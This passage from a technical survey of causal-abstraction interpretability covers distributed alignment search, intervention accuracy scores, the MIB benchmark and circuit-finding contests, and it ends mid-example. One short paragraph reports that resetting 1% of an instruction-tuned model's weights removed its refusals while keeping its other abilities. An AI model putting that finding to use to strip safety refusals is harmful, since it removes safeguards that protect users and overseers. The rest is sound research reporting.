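Pairing variables with parts of a network is the difficult step, and single neurons, the obvious candidates, are often the wrong unit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network that detects whether two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal. One neuron computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another *x*₂ − *x*₁, and each outputs 0 when its result is negative. The inputs are equal exactly when both neurons output 0. The first neuron alone can't represent equality, since it also outputs 0 when *x*₁ is smaller.

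Choosing the right group of neurons may not be enough either. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂" for inputs that are 0 (false) or 1 (true). Its two hidden neurons are

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and it answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. Suppose that *h*₁ stands for the first input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input should turn the answer from false to true. Swapping *h*₁ raises it from −0.34 to 0.60, but the total is then only 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

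The test failed because the hidden neurons are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. Rotating them back recovers *x*₁ exactly as the first coordinate and *x*₂ exactly as the second. Swapping the first coordinate and then returning to the original neurons gives *h*₁ = 0.60 and *h*₂ = 1.28, a total of 1.88, and the network answers "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. Let *h*_b and *h*_s be a layer's activations on the base and the source, and let *R* be a matrix whose *k* columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. DAS replaces *h*_b with

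*h* = *h*_b + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*_s − *R*ᵀ*h*_b)

*R*ᵀ*h* gives the *k* coordinates of *h* along the chosen directions. The formula removes the base's coordinates, inserts the source's, and leaves everything perpendicular to those directions unchanged. To find good directions, DAS starts from a random *R* and makes many swaps. The causal model supplies the target output for each swap, and the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives that target after the swap. Gradient descent adjusts *R* to lower the average loss while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher still chooses the layer, the position in the text and the number of directions *k*.

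DAS located causal variables better than competing methods in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, but it does not always find one. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, but that no rotation aligns its activations with the carry. The model may not compute a carry, or it may encode one in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. A more flexible map might find an encoded carry, but with no restrictions on the map, researchers can make any algorithm fit any network.

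### Equality and word meanings

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on a puzzle from psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, (*w*, *x*) and (*y*, *z*), and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a three-layer network that solved the puzzle perfectly, then tested three accounts of how it did so. In the first, the network works out whether *w* = *x* and whether *y* = *z*, then compares the results. In the second, it has a variable only for whether *w* = *x*. In the third, it stores only which object *w* is.

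With 16 neurons per layer and eight directions for each variable, the account with both equalities had an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. The account with one equality scored 0.90, and the one in which the network stores *w* scored 0.52, about chance. When the search covered groups of neurons instead of rotations, the account with both equalities scored only 0.60, so a researcher limited to neurons would probably have rejected the correct explanation. In the third layer, its DAS score was 0.50, as expected if the network had already combined the equalities into an answer. These scores are the best of three training runs and were measured on the same data that DAS used to learn the rotation. As a control, the researchers applied DAS to untrained networks. It raised the IIA when the hidden layer was far larger than the input but not in small networks, so a high score is stronger evidence in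 a small network.

Their second experiment used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differ in one word, and some contain "not". "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but "not playing sitars" does not imply "not playing instruments". The proposed causal model has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for negation, which reverses the answer. In layer 9, the causal model reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.51 for the closest alignment to individual neurons. The paper also gives nine figures for a search over groups of neurons, but they all match those from the equality puzzle, so one set is probably a copying error.

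That perfect score was misleading. When the researchers trained a second rotation inside the subspace for "the first word implies the second", they could separate out the identity of the first word with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT was therefore storing the two words there, and a later layer could work out the relation from them. The equality network had also passed the main test, but it scored 0.51 on this additional check, so it had computed whether the objects matched and discarded their identities.

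### Price limits in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter instruction-following language model. They gave it a price and two limits and told it to answer "yes" if the price was between them. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They kept the limits between $2.50 and $7.50 apart because the model made more errors outside that range and they wanted a behaviour they could explain. They tested four causal models, each of which solves the task perfectly. The version of DAS they used also learns how many directions a variable needs.

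| Proposed variable | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? (two variables) | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Both limits, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The score of 0.72 is not much above the 0.60 that the same test gives for arbitrary directions, so it is weak evidence of even partial success. The first two hypotheses are compatible, because the first is the second with one of its checks left unspecified. Finding two variables at once is harder than finding one, so 0.86 for the pair is stronger evidence about the whole algorithm than 0.90 for one of them.

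To test whether the alignment worked beyond its training questions, the researchers changed the task without retraining the rotation. An alignment learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 0.83 when they added irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". On 1,000 questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the IIA was still 0.71, which suggests that it used much the same mechanism and narrowly missed the right answer. When they ran DAS on an untrained network of the same size, the best alignment scored 0.69, hardly better than always giving the most common answer (0.66). That alignment fell to 0 on these robustness checks, which makes the checks at least as persuasive as the original scores.

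### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If a causal variable helps a model get answers right, the model should be more likely to answer wrongly when it fails to compute that variable. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used DAS to locate variables from causal models proposed in earlier research, then changed the questions in ways that should not affect the answers. For example, replacing the dollar sign in the price task lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

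Their best method, counterfactual simulation, takes a new question whose answer nobody has checked and copies its value of the causal variable into several questions that the model answers correctly. It then records how often the outputs match the causal model's predictions. If they usually match, the model has probably computed the variable correctly for the new question. The researchers compared this method with the model's confidence (the probability it gives to its output) and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the activations at the end of the prompt. Guessing would score 0.5, and ranking every right answer above every wrong one would score 1.

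| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price limits, different currency format | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Who received the object in a sentence, different language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text added | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

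Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings with changed questions. On the price task, the probe scored 0.96 on familiar questions but fell to 0.63 when the currency format changed. This supports the earlier point that a model may not use all the information that can be decoded from it. But counterfactual simulation depends on knowing what to look for. On the price task, a simpler version scored 0.62 when it compared the first few words of output without first identifying which of them gave the answer. On familiar exam questions, counterfactual simulation (0.79) did slightly worse than the model's confidence (0.81). Huang and colleagues think this is because those questions span law, algebra and many other subjects, so the only causal model they could write down covered little more than the multiple-choice format.

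They also found that a higher IIA generally meant better predictions, except when it was already close to 1. Some activations in early layers had a high IIA but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes the variables they represent correctly whether or not its final answer is right. An auditor looking for errors would therefore need to choose a variable near the step that tends to fail.

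### One network, several algorithms

An IIA of 0.7 could mean that the causal model is right about most inputs or that it is a misleading account of all of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explored the first possibility by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They tested whether each layer held the separate numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. The network held the numbers separately up to layer 4, and only the total remained by layer 11. Between those layers, none of the partial-sum models was fully accurate, but "first plus second" did better than the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second.

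The hypothesis that the network holds the total had a perfect IIA at every layer. This result is trivial because the total is the answer, and swapping everything that determines the answer always changes the answer. The researchers therefore measured an explanation's strength as well as its faithfulness. They let different causal models explain different inputs, and defined strength as the share of inputs assigned to a model with some real internal structure.

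The clearest result came from a second task, evaluating logical expressions built from "and", "or" and "not", with 64 possible inputs. At an IIA of 1, each causal model covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another covered 88%. With the threshold lowered to 0.8, single models already covered every input, so combining them made no difference. The combining algorithm starts with the model that covers the most inputs and then adds others, so a combination always covers at least as much as its best member, and only the size of the improvement is informative. The algorithm also uses the results of the swaps to decide which model explains which input. This shows where each model works, but not why the network would treat those inputs differently.

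### Adding months in base ten

When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B usually answers "February". Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays and hours. Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, like numbers on a clock face, which suggested that the model might instead move six places around the circle.

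They first used DAS to find where the model combines its inputs. Just before the last part of layer 18, they could swap the starting month between two questions with an IIA of over 95%. Just after that part, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, and they could swap the resulting month instead. Ordinary addition followed a similar pattern in the same layer. But these results alone would also fit a model that moved around a circle in layer 18.

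Swaps between different tasks showed that the model answers questions about months by computing an ordinary sum and then converting it to a month. When the researchers copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. The expected sum appeared in over 60% of such swaps, counting a strange "echo" in which the model answered 114 instead. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but produced different numbers, so the model still had the full sum at this point. In the other direction, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February". Even when it got the month wrong, as with twenty months after October, it had often computed the right sum (30) and then failed to convert it.

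The researchers could also see how the model adds. Its activations contain signals that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. The signal with period 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even, and the one with period 10 gives its last digit. One would expect a signal with period 12 if the model counted in months, but there is none. Adding the two inputs within each period gives the sum without a separate carry, which may be why no rotation could isolate a carry in the same model.

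Just 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. Neurons can therefore be a useful unit of analysis, but the researchers found these ones by checking which neurons wrote to the directions that DAS had identified. They studied only one model and only questions about moving forward in time, and they did not work out how the model converts 14 to February. They also had to make the repeating signals ten times stronger than normal to steer the answers, so other parts of the model may also influence the result.

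### What the analyst has to supply

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where" because researchers first propose an algorithm, then look for it in the activations. DAS automates only the search. Wu and colleagues found the best of four explanations of Alpaca's behaviour, but their results would not have revealed a fifth that they hadn't considered. Researchers also can't test every possible algorithm, because adding useless steps to one always produces another that solves the same task. The findings also depend on how specific the proposed algorithm is. In the study of months, DAS worked nearly perfectly with variables for the starting month, the number of months to add and the result, but this didn't show that the model added in base ten. Showing that required a hypothesis with a separate variable for the sum.

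Negative results are harder to interpret than positive ones. Wu and colleagues argue that an IIA of 1 would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A low score could mean that the hypothesis is wrong, that the researcher looked in the wrong layer, that the network encodes the variable non-linearly, or that training converged on a poor rotation.

The analyst also needs to know what the output should be after every swap. This is easy for sums and price limits, but nobody can write down the full procedure for recognising a melanoma. An auditor of the skin-cancer classifier could still propose a single variable, "there is a ruler", and swap it between photographs. But to calculate an IIA, the auditor would have to say in advance which diagnoses should change, and that also depends on the lesion in ways no simple causal model describes. Huang and colleagues mention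 attempts to automatically propose causal models, but their own experiments used models that other researchers had already proposed and verified.

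## How do the causal methods compare on shared tests?

Scores for causal methods are hard to compare when researchers each choose their own test tasks. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) to test different methods on the same tasks and models. One track tests whether a method can find the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. The other tests whether it can find the activations that hold one variable of a proposed causal model, as DAS does by learning a rotation.

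MIB uses four open-weight language models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). It includes a model in a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

| Task | Example | Training examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" (Mary) | 10,000 |
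| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 34,400 additions, 17,400 subtractions |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered options | 110 |
| ARC | School science questions with four options | 2,251 easy, 1,119 harder |
| RAVEL (second track only) | "Paris is on the continent of" (Europe) | 100,000 |

In the IOI sentence, John is the subject and Mary the indirect object, so the model has to name the person who appears only once. Even small models can do this, which has made IOI one of the most studied tasks in the field. Each sentence has a counterfactual version with a different answer, such as one in which Mary gives the apple and the answer is John.

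Anyone can download the training data and a public test set. For the private test set, researchers upload their results and the benchmark's organisers score them. The private IOI sentences contain names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data, so a method can't succeed by fitting particular names (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

### Scoring a circuit

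The first track treats a network as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's activations separately. Its edges carry the output of one node to another. A circuit is a subset of this graph that is supposed to account for a behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by running the model on the original sentence while replacing the activations outside the circuit with those from the counterfactual sentence. If the circuit accounts for the behaviour, the model still answers "Mary".

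Let *m* be the model's raw score (logit) for the original answer minus its score for the counterfactual answer. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *N* is the full network and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component at its counterfactual value. Suppose the full model prefers Mary by 4 points and the empty circuit prefers John by 4. A circuit that prefers Mary by 2 points has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. One that prefers her by 6 points has a faithfulness of 1.25. It overshoots the full model, perhaps because it omits components that normally lower Mary's score.

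Researchers compute *f* for circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the network upwards, and summarise the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If circuits of every size matched the full model, the CPR would be 1 and the CMD would be 0. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help the model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

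The best-performing methods in the original benchmark avoid testing components one at a time. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of a swap as the change in an activation multiplied by the gradient of *m* with respect to that activation. A variant with integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs, because the gradient at one point can be a poor guide to a large change. Arad and colleagues give these CMD scores on the private test set:

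| Model and task | Random circuits | EAP | EAP with integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Llama, easy science | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Llama, harder science | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

On the first three rows, the circuits come very close to the full model. The fit is worse for science questions, which vary more and require knowledge. The random scores are near 0.75 because of how the benchmark measures the area. A random half of a network usually recovers almost none of the behaviour, and the next size measured is the whole network, where *f* is 1 by definition. The area under the straight line between those two points is 0.25, which leaves 0.75 above the curve.

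A faithful circuit need not be the right one, since different subsets of a network can produce the same outputs. InterpBench uses a network that researchers trained to implement a circuit they had chosen, so the correct circuit is known. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a random ranking of the edges scores 0.44, EAP scores 0.73, and the two versions with integrated gradients score 0.71 and 0.81. All three methods find real structure, but none recovers the circuit exactly. The methods also rank differently on InterpBench than they do on CMD. A version of EAP that inserts average activations instead of counterfactual ones has poor CMD scores on real models (0.25 for IOI on Gemma, against 0.06 for ordinary EAP), but it beats ordinary EAP on InterpBench with a score of 0.78. This result comes from only one artificial network, but it is a reason not to treat CMD as a measure of whether a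 method has found the true mechanism.

### Contests over circuits

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, used MIB for an open contest in 2025. Four teams entered ten methods, eight of them for circuits. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several existing methods. Nikankin and colleagues filtered out edges that seemed to help on some samples of a task and hurt on others. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

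The averaging method had the best CPR on IOI, scoring 1.88 on Qwen, compared with 1.63 for EAP with integrated gradients. Nikankin and colleagues' method did especially well on CMD for IOI, with 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.01 on Qwen, although the baselines had left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions with Llama, its CMD was 0.45, far worse than EAP's 0.09. Brunello and colleagues' method matched the best CMD for IOI on GPT-2 but scored 0.57 on Qwen. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. Most entries covered only some of the models, which they think could reflect limits on memory or computing time.

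*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) later reported a much higher average CPR on the leaderboard, with 5.6 for its method, MAttr, against 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr gives every component a trainable score. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size *k*, keeps roughly the *k* components with the highest scores, and blends the others towards their counterfactual activations. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because *k* varies, one training run produces a ranking that works for circuits of every size.

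A perfect imitation of the model has a CPR of 1, so a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits overshoot the model's behavior rather than match it. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit, so a large overshoot at one circuit size can hide poor performance at another. They also object that large circuits dominate the area it measures. They therefore propose a second measure, compactness, which is based on how often a circuit still prefers the original answer and gives more weight to small circuits.

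Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, make the more basic criticism that faithfulness measures what a circuit can do when the rest of the network is disrupted, but not whether the intact model depends on it. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, for example, one group of attention heads copies the right name to the output, and a backup group takes over if it fails. When they scored heads without allowing for this, the backup heads seemed more important than the primary heads (0.74 against 0.14). When they also held downstream components at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the primary heads scored higher (1.16 against 0.60).

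Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method, JuntaLearner, looks for sets of components whose joint removal does the most damage. They score it on two new measures, "kill" and "net". Kill is the performance a model loses when someone patches the circuit. Net subtracts the average damage to other tasks from kill, because removing a general-purpose component harms almost any task. They report that JuntaLearner beat MAttr's released circuits on both measures and on CMD, using MIB's public test set. They designed kill and net to match JuntaLearner's goal, so the CMD result is more convincing. MAttr still leads on the measure used in the leaderboard's average. The main difference between the two papers is how they define a good circuit.

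### DAS, neurons and SAE features

The second track uses interchange interventions, and its scores are IIA percentages. For multiple-choice questions, the variables are the position of the correct option and the letter the model should output. For sums, the variable is the carry. The table shows the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The scores for random directions come from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), and the others come from Arad and colleagues.

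| What the researcher swaps | Letter, Llama | Position, Llama | Carry, Llama | Carry, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions | 16 (31) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |
| The whole activation vector | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |
| Principal components | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| SAE features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Single neurons | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
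| DAS directions | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |

Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which principal components, SAE features or neurons to swap. It uses the same kind of labelled pairs as DAS, so those three rows differ mainly in the set of units available to swap.

At the best layer, scores for the letter are close to 100 even when the researcher swaps the whole vector, so finding the letter is as trivial as finding the total in GPT-2's sums. The position of the correct option is a better test. Swapping the whole vector works 68% of the time at the best layer, compared with 91% for DAS, which shows that DAS has separated the position from other information in the same activations.

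Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features do worse than ordinary neurons. Across the multiple-choice, science, carry and RAVEL tests, 16 combinations of model and variable have scores for both, and neurons have the higher average in all 16. This counts against SAEs because they are meant to provide better units than neurons. However, the tests don't cover their other main use, suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The results also don't rule out better unsupervised methods. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activations into regions with their own centres and local directions, and reports consistent improvements over the unsupervised baselines on multiple choice and RAVEL. Using only the centres preserved its RAVEL scores, which suggests that some variables correspond to where an activation lies rather than how far it extends along one direction.

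### Is the carry missing?

DAS does much worse on the carry. Random directions score 26%, probably because the swap should leave the answer unchanged in about a quarter of the test pairs. If so, DAS closes 38% of the gap between no intervention and a perfect score on Llama, and 7% on Gemma. These figures need some care because the arithmetic scores differ between versions of the MIB paper. Muratore and Mathis note the discrepancy and use the version they could reproduce from the released code.

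Either DAS failed to find the carry or the models don't compute one. The second explanation now looks more likely, at least for Llama. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) had proposed an alternative, tracing arithmetic in language models to a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a number falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. For 17 + 25, one neuron might raise the scores of answers in the forties, another those of even answers and another those of answers ending in 2. Together they raise the score of 42 the most, without any of them computing a carry. The repeating signals that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama are more orderly, but they don't require a carry either.

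Other methods also reach about the same score. Muratore and Mathis developed an alternative to DAS that reached 64% at Llama's best layer, almost the same as DAS, and a non-linear version of DAS in the BlackboxNLP contest reached 65%. But researchers have found carries in networks that seem to compute them. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) trained a small recurrent network to add four-bit binary numbers and accurately located its carries with their own method and with DAS. Llama may still hold a carry that all of these methods miss, but a failure of DAS alone would not explain why several methods reach only about the same score, or why they succeed on a simpler network.

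A causal model can be a set of heuristics rather than a textbook algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) identifies the cues that seem to drive a language model's comparisons, then uses DAS to test whether those cues are present in its activations and affect its answers. Researchers could test heuristics for addition in the same way, although a causal model made of many small heuristics would need many variables, each with only a small effect on the answer.

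### Gains on RAVEL, and cheaper searches

RAVEL tests whether a method can separate facts about the same thing. If a researcher swaps the continent of Paris for that of a city in Asia, the model should change its answer about the continent but not about the language. Hirlimann and colleagues, the only team to enter the second track of the BlackboxNLP contest, made large gains on RAVEL by adding non-linear functions to DAS during training. One version used a small neural network, and a simpler one used only the fixed hyperbolic tangent function.

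| Variable, on Llama | DAS | Simpler non-linear version | Version with a neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Carry in addition | 54 | 53 | not entered |

Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method may find a variable the model doesn't have, and they want more controls before anyone treats these gains as discoveries about the model. Two results are mildly reassuring. The neural network did no better than the simpler version on RAVEL, so the gains don't depend on the most flexible option. The simpler version also didn't raise the score for the carry, which it might have done if it could construct any variable the researchers asked for.

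Other work tries to speed up the search. Researchers who don't know where a variable is located have to train DAS separately at many layers and word positions. Chang and colleagues first record how a change in each variable should affect the output, and how swaps at each location actually affect it. They then match the two sets of effects using optimal transport, a technique for pairing two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and run DAS only where the match is good. On multiple-choice questions given to Gemma, this was about 20 times faster than a full search, with similar accuracy.

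Muratore and Mathis's method doesn't require the researcher to write down a full algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher supplies only the four possible letters and a rule that the swap should transfer the preferred position from one question to the other. The model's own probabilities provide the training targets. At its best layer, the method matched or slightly exceeded the published DAS scores on most of the multiple-choice and science tests, but it had used more data and more training. When both were held equal, the two methods performed about the same, so labels gave DAS little advantage. For sums, however, someone still has to solve the problem before listing the possible answers.

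### Changing the text instead of the activations

MIB is of little use for judging explanations such as "the complaint about the food lowered the predicted rating", which concern a concept in the input and not a location in the network. CEBaB, which Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, tests explanations of this kind on short restaurant reviews. People rewrote the reviews to change one aspect at a time: food, service, ambiance or noise. If *x* is the original review and *x*′ the rewritten one, the effect on a classifier *N* is

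effect = *N*(*x*′) − *N*(*x*)

where *N* gives the probability of each rating from one to five stars. An explanation method has to estimate this effect without using the rewritten review, and its error is the distance between the estimate and the measured effect. The test is causal, and it works even for a model whose activations nobody can see. A method can do well on it without identifying anything inside the network.

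Human rewriting is expensive, and someone asked to make a review more negative about the food may also make the whole review sound angrier. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses a language model to write the counterfactuals instead. It specifies a structural causal model of how each text comes about, changes one concept, and lets that change affect any concepts that depend on it before the language model writes the new text. The datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence prediction. Existing explanation methods left substantial room for improvement when tested on them. As with other simulated data, the texts may be tidier than real ones.

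### Tasks outside the benchmarks

The largest model in MIB has eight billion weights, and every task has a short answer that researchers know in advance. The leaderboard therefore does not test behaviour with no single correct output, such as holding a long conversation or giving advice. Arora and colleagues studied one such behaviour, refusal, by training MAttr on a judge's ratings of whether a model had refused a request. They found that resetting 1% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their values before fine-tuning removed its refusals while preserving its other abilities.

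MIB also does not test whether anyone understands a circuit after finding it. Its nodes are large, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that whole attention heads and MLP blocks give a coarser description than individual neurons. Identifying the right heads does not explain what each one does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this step, in which AI agents try to explain the components of InterpBench's known circuits and how they work together.

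The most important omission for an auditor is the model's mistakes. MIB leaves out models that do badly on a task, and the published methods train only on questions the model answers correctly. Muratore and Mathis removed that filter, using 2,241 science questions of which Gemma answered about 80% correctly. They trained one set of directions on the correct answers and another on Gemma's own probabilities, then copied activations from one question into another. When Gemma had answered the first question wrongly, the swap transferred its wrong answer in 72.1% of cases with the directions trained on correct answers and in 85.9% with those trained on its own probabilities. On MIB's usual score, which counts only correct answers, the directions trained on correct answers did slightly better, at 71.5% against 70.0%.

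## Does a high intervention score prove that the explanation is right?

The usual evidence that a network runs a proposed algorithm is a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). DAS trains a rotation of the activations to get a high score, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any alignment map, meaning any invertible function that re-expresses the activations so that each variable has its own coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some alignment map gives a perfect score. If there are no limits on the map, a perfect score is therefore no evidence of which algorithm the network runs.

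### A map that does the sums itself

The two-digit sums from earlier show why the theorem holds. There are 8,100 of them, so a layer can produce at most 8,100 different sets of activations at the equals sign. In a simplified version of the proof, the alignment map gives each sum a serial number and writes it into two coordinates, one labelled "carry" and the other "everything else". For example, 17 + 25 might become (700, 700) and 30 + 47 might become (2000, 2000).

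Swapping the carry coordinate from the second sum into the first gives (2000, 700). This pair never occurs in normal use, so whoever designs the map can convert it back into any activations they like. The two serial numbers identify both sums, which together determine the causal model's answer, 32. The designer therefore maps (2000, 700) to activations that make the network output 32. Doing the same for all 65.6 million pairs gives an IIA of 100%. The network need not compute a carry, because the map contains a table of answers and the network only has to be able to output them. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer to cover algorithms with many variables.

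| Assumption | What it contributes | Does it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone could list the possible inputs one by one | Unused activations remain for every swap | Yes, for text and digital images |
| Different inputs produce different activations in every layer | The map can tell the inputs apart | Almost certainly for untrained transformers, ignoring rounding |
| In every layer, some activations produce each possible answer | The map has somewhere to send each swap | Usually, although some language models may be unable to output certain words |
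| The network has a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and a spare one in each layer | Each variable gets its own coordinate | Probably, for a large network and a simple algorithm |
| The network solves the task | Network and algorithm agree when nobody intervenes | The researcher can check |

A rotation can't do this because it preserves all distances and angles. Once it has placed the ordinary activations, it can't also send each mixture to a separately chosen destination. The theorem also doesn't show that anyone could learn the required map from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

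### Perfect scores from untrained models

To see whether training can find such maps, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can also bend the space of activations. They tested it on indirect object identification, using open language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, and it outputs the other person's name.

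Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task. Yet the reversible map reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. A random network has no method for finding the right name, so the map must have supplied one. These models also violate the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

How complex a map had to be to score well was more informative than the score itself. The largest model began to do the task around training step 3,000, but a reversible map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only as training advanced. Linear maps came close only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance. This suggests that training had put the order of the names into a form that a simple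 map could use. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may supply part of the solution too.

On the hierarchical equality puzzle, rotations had shown that the separate comparisons were no longer accessible in the third layer. With the reversible map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer showed where the network does what. The most flexible map also scored over 80% on an untrained network. The hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object still failed with every map, scoring around 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible map was too small, because the activations seem to contain that identity. A low score from a flexible map may therefore reflect the map's size rather than a fault in the hypothesis.

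They call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled middle ground between allowing only rotations and allowing any map. The first option may miss variables that the network encodes in some other way, and the second can confirm any explanation. Researchers had a similar argument about probes and did not agree on how complex a probe should be.

### Joining gender to verb number

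Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* describes false explanations that pass the test with linear maps and sometimes with pure rotations. Its main example is a rule that no competent English speaker or language model follows, in which the gender of the subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Under this rule, "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are".

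Suppose that two numbers describe a model's activations at the subject. The first, *g*, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second, *n*, controls the verb. The model says "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so *n* is −0.5 for each:

man = (−1, −0.5)  woman = (1, −0.5)

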